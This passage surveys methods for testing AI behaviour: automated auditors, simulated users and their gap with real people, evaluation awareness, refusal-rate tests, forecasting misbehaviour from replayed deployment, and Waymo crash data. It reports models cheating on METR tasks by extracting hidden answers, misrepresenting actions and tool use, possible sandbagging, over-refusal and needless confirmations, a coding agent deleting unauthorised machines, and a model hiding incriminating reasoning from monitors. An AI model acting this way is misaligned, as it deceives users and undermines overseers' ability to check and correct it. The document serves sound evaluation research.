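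1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation and what to look for. It might ask the auditor to find out whether an assistant that handles a company's accounts would help a manager hide losses.
2. The auditor makes a plan, writes the target's standing instructions (the system prompt) and invents tools for it.
3. The auditor sends a message as the user. If the target calls a tool, the auditor writes the result. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
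4. The judge reads the transcript and scores it on several dimensions, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.
5. Researchers read the most worrying transcripts.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) brought the number of seed instructions to 181. Two auditors from different companies each ran every seed once, which gave 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by taking an action nobody had requested and then misrepresenting it.

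Petri can find failures and compare two models on the same seeds, but it cannot estimate how often users will meet those failures. Its scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out a behaviour, and Anthropic calls that number largely arbitrary. Importance sampling could correct for this only if testers knew how common each situation is in real use, and no one knows how often models encounter managers who hide losses.

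Bloom, a companion to Petri, examines one behaviour in depth rather than covering many thinly. The researcher describes the behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's delusions, and Bloom generates many scenarios that might prompt it. According to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software, an auditor then plays the user and imitates the tools, and a judge scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. The judge also scores how realistic the scenario was and whether the target model seemed to notice the test. Because the scenarios vary with Bloom's settings, Anthropic asks researchers to publish the configuration with their results.

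The third version of Petri, also from 2026, integrates Bloom and lets researchers change the auditor and the target separately. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that others would see the results as neutral.

### Simulated customers compared with people

All of these tests assume that a language model behaves enough like a human user to stand in for one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues checked this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) by replacing the simulated customer in τ-bench with people. They recruited 451 adults online to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three people per task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent (GPT-5.2) and the automatic grading stayed the same.

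| Measure | People | Simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent solved | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

The agent did better with most general-purpose models as simulated customers than it did with people. These models tended to supply names, addresses and order numbers at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they politely tried something else instead of complaining. With the most favourable simulated customer, the agent failed 22.2 per cent of the tasks, compared with 36.4 per cent with people, so a developer would have underestimated its failure rate by about two fifths. With four models trained specifically to imitate people, the agent did worse than with real people,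 which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following the instructions for the role.

A simulated customer that talks unlike a person can still give a useful estimate of an agent's success rate. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success with simulated and human customers at each difficulty level. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent's success rate differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, barely more than the 8.1 points between separate groups of people. GPT-5.1 resembled people more closely overall, but the difference in success rate was 17.2 points. A tester who wants to know how often an agent succeeds should choose a simulator by how closely the agent's success rate matches its rate with people, not by how natural the simulator's messages sound.

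The automatic grader was a larger problem. Of the conversations that it failed, people considered 70.6 per cent successful. Of those that it passed, they considered 33 per cent unsuccessful or only partly successful. If these shares apply to the agent's 63.6 per cent success rate, people would have put the rate at about 68 per cent but disagreed with the grader on nearly half of the conversations. People can be wrong too, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the shop's rules forbid. The participants were also playing a role and had no money at stake.

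Simulated customers are also hard to fix by telling them how people behave. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some features of its messages became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. More capable models are not reliably better at simulating users, as Naous and colleagues had also found in 2025. Dou and colleagues had more success that year when they gave simulated users profiles of particular people. The results from these simulated users agreed better with human ratings.

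Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, much like pairing simulated drives with track tests. The tests with people need repeating for each kind of user, because one group of mostly English-speaking Americans cannot represent everyone. Seshadri and colleagues examined differences between groups of people on the shop tasks.

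### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, created a more direct comparison between simulation and use. Its Vending-Bench, published in February 2025, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent orders goods by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee, often for months of simulated time. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula stands in for customers, calculating sales from the price, season, weather and similar factors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly tripled its money on average but lost money in some runs.

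In March and April 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic let the same model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment they called Project Vend. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800 in a month. The model found suppliers for unusual requests, but it readily agreed to lower prices, gave discount codes to staff who asked for them, and sold metal cubes at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for drinks that cost about $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

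The simulation used a formula for customer demand, so it left out conversations with customers. In the real shop, customers asked for discounts, claimed that colleagues had got better prices, and ordered a tungsten cube as a joke, and these conversations caused many of the losses. A second phase with newer models and better tools largely stopped the losses, but staff could still talk the AI running the shop into bad ideas, such as a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, a kind of trade that the United States banned in 1958.

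Another kind of failure had appeared in Vending-Bench before it appeared in the real shop. In the simulation, every model had runs that went off course, for example because it misread a delivery date and then acted on the mistake for weeks. In the real shop, the model made up a conversation with an employee who did not exist, and later said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The comparison showed which people were missing from the simulation, and Andon Labs has since added dishonest suppliers, price negotiations and customers who demand refunds. One shop and a few simulated runs are too few to show how large the gap between the simulation and the real shop is on average.

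### Recognising a test

Simulated users cause another problem if the model under test notices that they are not real. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured it by showing models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

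This shows that a model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it considers the possibility of a test unprompted. Researchers therefore also count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning, without being asked, that it may be in a test. That count is a lower limit because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A model can also mistake a real conversation for a test, and OpenAI has compared how often models suspect a test in real and replayed traffic.

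A model's recognition that it is being tested makes the result misleading only if the model then behaves differently. A model that refuses to help with fraud whether or not it suspects a test gives a valid result either way. Another model may be more careful because it expects a grader, or less careful because it believes that nobody can get hurt, so the test can overstate or understate how careful it would be in real use. Comparing transcripts that mention testing with those that do not cannot establish what effect the suspicion had, because a far-fetched scenario may make a model both suspicious and cautious even if the suspicion does not cause the caution.

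Better evidence comes from reducing a model's awareness that it is being tested and seeing how its behaviour changes. Developers report such results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, these models misbehave more when they are less aware of being tested. In studies of other models, worrying behaviour was less common where awareness was lower. A test result may therefore understate misbehaviour in one model and overstate it in another.

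Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises the concern. A model could also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, partly by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts, but it also intends to keep other arguments that do not depend on the model being unaware that it is being tested.

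### Making tests harder to recognise

Some signs of a test are mistakes in the simulation, such as a tool whose replies contradict each other or a user who says implausible things. Others are necessary because of what is being tested. For example, testing whether an agent would misuse a password requires leaving one where the agent can find it. Petri 2.0 tries to remove the mistakes. Another model checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite if one seems unrealistic, and the developers rewrote many seeds with more background and specific names. Across Claude models, the two changes together reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3 per cent.

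Misbehaviour stayed at broadly similar levels, but several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the developers concluded that this was probably because the new scenarios placed the temptation later and among more routine material, and some models missed it. Such experiments are hard to interpret because a change meant to hide the test can also change what the model sees, so a difference in behaviour may have nothing to do with awareness of being tested.

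The realism win rate is a more sensitive measure. It is the share of comparisons in which a judge, shown a test transcript and a real one, mistakes the test for the real one. A judge that cannot tell them apart does so half the time. In scenarios that tempted a coding agent to cheat, Anthropic raised this rate from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent by giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and program code. Even then, if a scenario was very high-stakes or implausible, the task itself revealed that it was a test.

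Dish, an add-on to Petri for coding agents, runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in products such as Claude Code. Meridian Labs explains that this software supplies its own system prompt and tools. The researcher can also load a real code repository, so the auditor does not have to invent files for the agent to read.

The auditor can also improve its messages before sending them. In a method called critique refinement, the target model criticises a draft's realism, then compares the rewritten version with the best one so far. *Improving Evaluation Realism* reports that this tripled the win rate for three of the four models tested and roughly halved unprompted mentions of testing. Worrying behaviour rose slightly in two Claude models and fell slightly in GPT-5.5. Dish also raised the win rate but hardly changed awareness of testing or behaviour.

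Even with both methods, the win rate stayed below 50 per cent, so the models could still tell tests from real use more often than not. The measure is also imperfect because judges tend to favour the transcript they read second. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the order alone changed the average win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points. Testers can average over both orders, but published win rates are comparable only if the judges and the order were the same.

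Making tests more realistic also takes computing power that testers could use to search for failures. On two Claude models, *Improving Evaluation Realism* compared critique refinement with an auditor that used a similar amount of computing power on more attempts, up to 235 turns instead of 30. The longer search found worse behaviour, but in less realistic conversations. A developer who wants examples of failures to repair may prefer the longer search, while one who wants to know how a model behaves when a conversation doesn't look like a test needs the more realistic conversations.

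### Three estimates from the same attempts

Real tools do not remove the need for judgement in grading. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, gives models software tasks and records how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so METR calls h the 50 per cent time horizon.

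In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate this horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how the evaluators count such attempts:

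| Cheating attempts count as | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It cheats on six, and of the other four it solves two and fails two. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 80 per cent if it counts as success, so the horizon is below 16 hours in the first case and above it in the second. Discarding the six attempts that involved cheating gives 50 per cent, but from only four attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding such attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

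Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as intended. This may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets past the checks. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It based its judgment that the model could not fully automate AI research on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend instead. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, and METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

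Cheating does not always affect a score this much. In a revised system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 11 unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and ran those problems again. The model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. BrowseComp gives equal weight to more than a thousand problems, whereas METR's estimate for a strong model depends on a small number of long tasks.

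### Single prompts and refusal rates

Many safety tests are much simpler than these simulations. They send one harmful request and record whether the model refuses. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) criticises both parts of this design. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe that harm would be. Whether a model refuses may be a poor indicator of both likelihood and severity.

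Business Standard reports Anthropic's view that a person in crisis may need an empathetic reply and directions to human help. A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect refusal rate but could still fail to provide either. In biology and computer security, the same question can come from a defender or an attacker, and a good answer may explain the principle without giving instructions. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful compliance.

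Tests that use single prompts miss harm that develops over a conversation. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and the questions gradually turn into preparation for a romance scam, though each might look harmless alone. Anthropic warns that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). It recommends having another model play the user and counting the whole conversation as a failure if any reply is inappropriate.

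This rule can change a score considerably. If each reply had an independent 1 per cent chance of being inappropriate, a conversation with 20 replies would fail with probability

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18,

or 18 per cent. Real replies are not independent, and a manipulative user makes the later ones riskier, so a developer cannot calculate the failure rate for conversations from a single-prompt test. Scores for conversations of different lengths are not directly comparable either.

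The recommended test depends on a simulated user and usually on a judge model, and both need checking. Anthropic warns that judge models may overlook harmful details, prefer longer answers or favour models from their own developer. It wants developers to compare the judges' scores with human experts' scores. In separate guidance, Anthropic calls simulated users "useful but imperfect" and asks testers to compare them with real use where possible. A simulated scammer as polite and forthcoming as the customers in τ-bench would probably reveal its purpose sooner than a real scammer would.

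Less than three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a public safety index that combines four existing tests with a new one, which uses common tricks to try to get past a model's refusals. The index rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would not score well. It still sorts requests into those a model should answer and those it should refuse, and the request from the person in crisis fits neither group.

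## Predictions checked after release

A developer whose chatbot is already in use can test a new model on real conversations instead of invented ones. The developer takes conversations with the current model, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and counts how many of the new replies are bad. This count is a forecast of the new model's misbehaviour rate, which the developer can check after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method, called deployment simulation, on OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers work at OpenAI, which now reports such forecasts in its system cards.

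### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
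4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the grader's instructions for each, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Because the sample is random, each situation appears in the test about as often as it did in recent use, which is not true of Petri's written scenarios.

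The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers used GPT-5 only as a source of conversations, so they forecast three releases. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate, sexual material or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply, and for these nine categories it also read the candidate's written reasoning. All the categories are rare, with rates from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies in real use of GPT-5.4.

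### Predicting the direction of change

Before a release, a developer wants to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. OpenAI already had a test for this, called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over the three releases:

| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
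|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

For large changes across all 20 categories, the simulation was right 84 per cent of the time.

The gap between 92 and 54 per cent is based on only 13 large changes. Three of the six that Challenging Prompts missed concern extremism. No model failed any of the test's extremism prompts, so it predicted no change, which counts as a miss. Without these three cases, the simulation got nine out of ten right and Challenging Prompts got seven. Only four of the 13 changes concern GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two.

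A developer also cannot know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so it is more useful to know how often a predicted change turns out to be real. According to the published rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 comparisons. The direction was right in ten of them, and in seven the real change was also that large.

The forecasts are also close to the real rates overall. Across all 60 combinations of category and release, the two have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 might have a forecast of 15 or 6.7. But some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the real rates. For GPT-5.4,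 the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of a factor of about 1.5 for both.

### No overall gain over unchanged rates

The study's main hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than an assumption that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. If a category has K bad replies among N, a forecast p receives the score

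−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

A lower score is better, and a prediction of p = K/N gets the lowest possible score. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. To test the average difference, the researchers reversed the signs of the 20 score differences in every possible combination. In about two thirds of the combinations, the simulation's average result was at least as good as its actual one (p-value = 0.6567), so the data do not support the hypothesis.

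These six categories, with rates per 100,000 replies, show some of the best and worst forecasts:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
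| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, which no one could have predicted from the old rates. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. Common categories have the most influence on the average score, and the simulation's average was worse than that of the old rates. It would have been better if fabricated facts were excluded, but much worse if lies about tools were. All five forecasts that were wrong by more than a factor of two were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

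Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. This grouping favours the simulation because it sorts the categories by how wrong the assumption of no change was, which was by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. Still, large changes matter most to a developer, and they cannot be predicted from the old rates alone.

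### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web, which the researchers call calculator hacking. It is the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they know of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases. When they simulated GPT-5.1's release in retrospect, the automated audit found it. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

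An audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003 per cent of replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in their sample of 700,000, with only a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion assumes that the audit detects every new behaviour that appears at least ten times, and one success is not enough to establish that.

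For GPT-5.4, the simulation underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. It predicted a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate, and the rate tripled. A forecast can fail in this way because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users' conversations have changed since the old model. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. If r(5.4→5.2) is GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rate in a simulation with GPT-5.2's conversations, and r(5.4) its rate in real use, then

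forecast / outcome = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first bracket contains the effect of changed conversations, and the second contains the effect of an unfaithful environment. These effects can cancel. If new conversations double the real rate and the environment doubles the simulated rate, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed. Because r(5.4→5.4) requires conversations with GPT-5.4, a developer can make this calculation only after release. Before release, the developer can compare a simulation of the old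 model with the old model's real rates, but has to assume that the new model will show similar errors.

Rates also drift while a model is in use. In a typical category, they varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the system prompt. Williams and colleagues therefore think they should have used only the most recent conversations rather than conversations from a long period.

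### What the researchers fixed in advance

The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They also registered the categories, the scoring rule, the statistical tests and the measurement period (7 to 21 days after release). After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They report that no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They then found two mistakes, one of which had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. The other was a typing error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse.

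| Version | Better than unchanged rates | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after the change to the simulation | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After both corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made before release were not significantly better than either alternative at the usual 5 per cent level. The advantage over Challenging Prompts appears only in the later versions, and the researchers say the corrected result should not count as confirmation. To their credit, they published all three versions, even though both corrections made their method look worse. The text of OpenAI's announcement reports the better results for large changes but not the failed overall comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*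 (2026) likewise gives only the 92 and 54 per cent figures.

### What the forecasts cover

The conversations come from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's API and the coding agent Codex. They applied the same filters to the forecasts and the outcomes, so the comparison is fair, but it does not show how well the method works for the excluded traffic. People may well use temporary chats for more sensitive subjects.

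Grader errors create a similar problem. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts, it halves both the forecast and the measured outcome, so the two can agree even though the real rate is twice as high. A successful forecast therefore shows that the developer can predict its graders' results. The graders' accuracy has to be checked separately, and for this the researchers relied on earlier validation for OpenAI's system cards.

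Each simulation also ends after one reply from the candidate model. The old model wrote all the earlier answers in the conversation, so the simulation may miss a habit that gradually misleads users over ten replies. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. For rarer behaviours, the researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. That would not help with failures that arise from a new ability or tool, because users of the old model had no reason to ask for things it could not do.

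### Can the model tell?

A model should be less likely to suspect a test when the test consists of real conversations. To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts as tests or real use. A monitor also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model.

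| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the grader) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
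| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions and answers) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

GPT-5.2 recognised between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the transcripts from each traditional test as tests. The format was often the clue, as with an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or doing homework.

One reason simulated use closely matched real use is that everything in a simulated transcript except the last reply is real. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations, whereas a candidate model has to continue another model's and might detect the difference. The GPT-5.4 forecast provides some evidence on whether this happens. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it mentioned being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use.

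A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests why simulated use scored slightly lower than real use. Models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and a simulation without simulated tools may contain fewer such surprises. If so, the simulation scored lower because it was incomplete.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

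Replaying a coding agent's work is much harder than replaying a chat. The agent may call tools hundreds of times, and the results depend on files and servers that have changed since. Letting an unreleased model loose on the live systems could cause the very damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the tools, as ToolEmu did in 2023, but gave it much more to work with:

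- the original session, so that it could return the same result to the same command;
- a copy of the program code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

The test covered about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 took over for the final turn. Another model compared the real and simulated endings, shown in random order. The realism win rate was 11.6 per cent without the extra material and 49.5 per cent with all of it, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

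That result depends on the judge, which was GPT-5.4 with instructions that the researchers had refined over eight rounds. A better judge might still find differences. Comparing the simulation's misbehaviour rates with known rates is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, OpenAI found the rates "just about" within the error bars of the real ones. This shows that the environment was fairly realistic for a model that behaves like the original. When a new model takes a very different path, the original session is less useful and the imitator has to invent more.

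### Forecasts without private data

Outside auditors have no access to OpenAI's conversations. To test how well auditors could forecast without them, the researchers repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used, which contains conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance.

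Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either. For the categories that depend on this reasoning, hiding it from the grader raised the average error from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An auditor could therefore use WildChat to spot large differences between models, but could not tell whether a developer's forecast was off by a factor of two. The researchers also warn that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others, since it consists of old ChatGPT conversations.

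### Use in system cards since the study

No other developer appears to have published a replication by October 2026. OpenAI has continued to use the method, but it could not properly complete the final step, checking the forecasts, for GPT-5.5. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI had changed its simulation too much since the GPT-5.5 card to compare that card's forecasts fairly with the real rates. It promised to make such checks possible in future.

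In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI predicts about 30 per cent fewer false claims of finished work than with GPT-5.5, and 10 per cent less concealed uncertainty. These changes are smaller than the simulation's median error, which was again a factor of 1.5 when OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.5 with that model's real use. OpenAI therefore compares two simulations with each other, so that errors common to both cancel out. It tested each change at the 10 per cent significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so one or two of the apparent changes could be due to chance.

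OpenAI's predictions for coding agents were partly checked. It replayed internal sessions with both models and predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring of its employees' real sessions then showed increases similar in size to those predicted. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those. OpenAI describes such behaviour as rare in absolute terms, but the blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-5.6* that Micah Carroll, the study's corresponding author, finds the results concerning. Some of the replayed sessions came from a pre-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based purely on an older model's use. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge,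 the realism win rate was 42 per cent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also states that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's graders for coding agents had relied on in the GPT-5.6 card. If the graders caught half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, flags would fall by half even if Astra behaved no better. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, and it found the evasion mostly in tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors. But rerunning the same graders after release could not show whether the drop in flags reflects better behaviour, because they would miss the same cases again.

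## Operating records and failures of deployed systems

Operating records cover real situations in their true proportions, including those nobody thought to test, so developers do not need to model traffic or simulate customers. But the records contain only what somebody noticed and wrote down, and developers may have replaced the software by the time they have this evidence.

### 271 million miles without a driver

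Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes a running comparison of its cars' crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel, about a third of them in Phoenix. Waymo's crash figures come from the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, requires from operators of driverless cars. The human figures come from police records and official estimates of miles driven.

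| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| – vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| – one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| – pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| – single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
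| – cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| – motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The totals in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. All rows include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a car has a limited ability to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo calculates 95 per cent confidence intervals by treating crashes as independent events that occur at a constant rate. Three serious crashes over this distance are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction lies between about 85 and 99 per cent. For injuries of any severity, the same method gives a reduction of 79 to 85 per cent. Chance therefore does not plausibly explain the difference. The count of three may still rise, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only once it has the police report.

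The intervals do not cover errors in the human benchmark. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700 and the reduction from 82 to 74 per cent. Location affects the result more, because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in the Phoenix one, while Waymo's rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five of its areas. The reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles mostly because the human crash rates differ. Waymo weights the benchmark by the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day.

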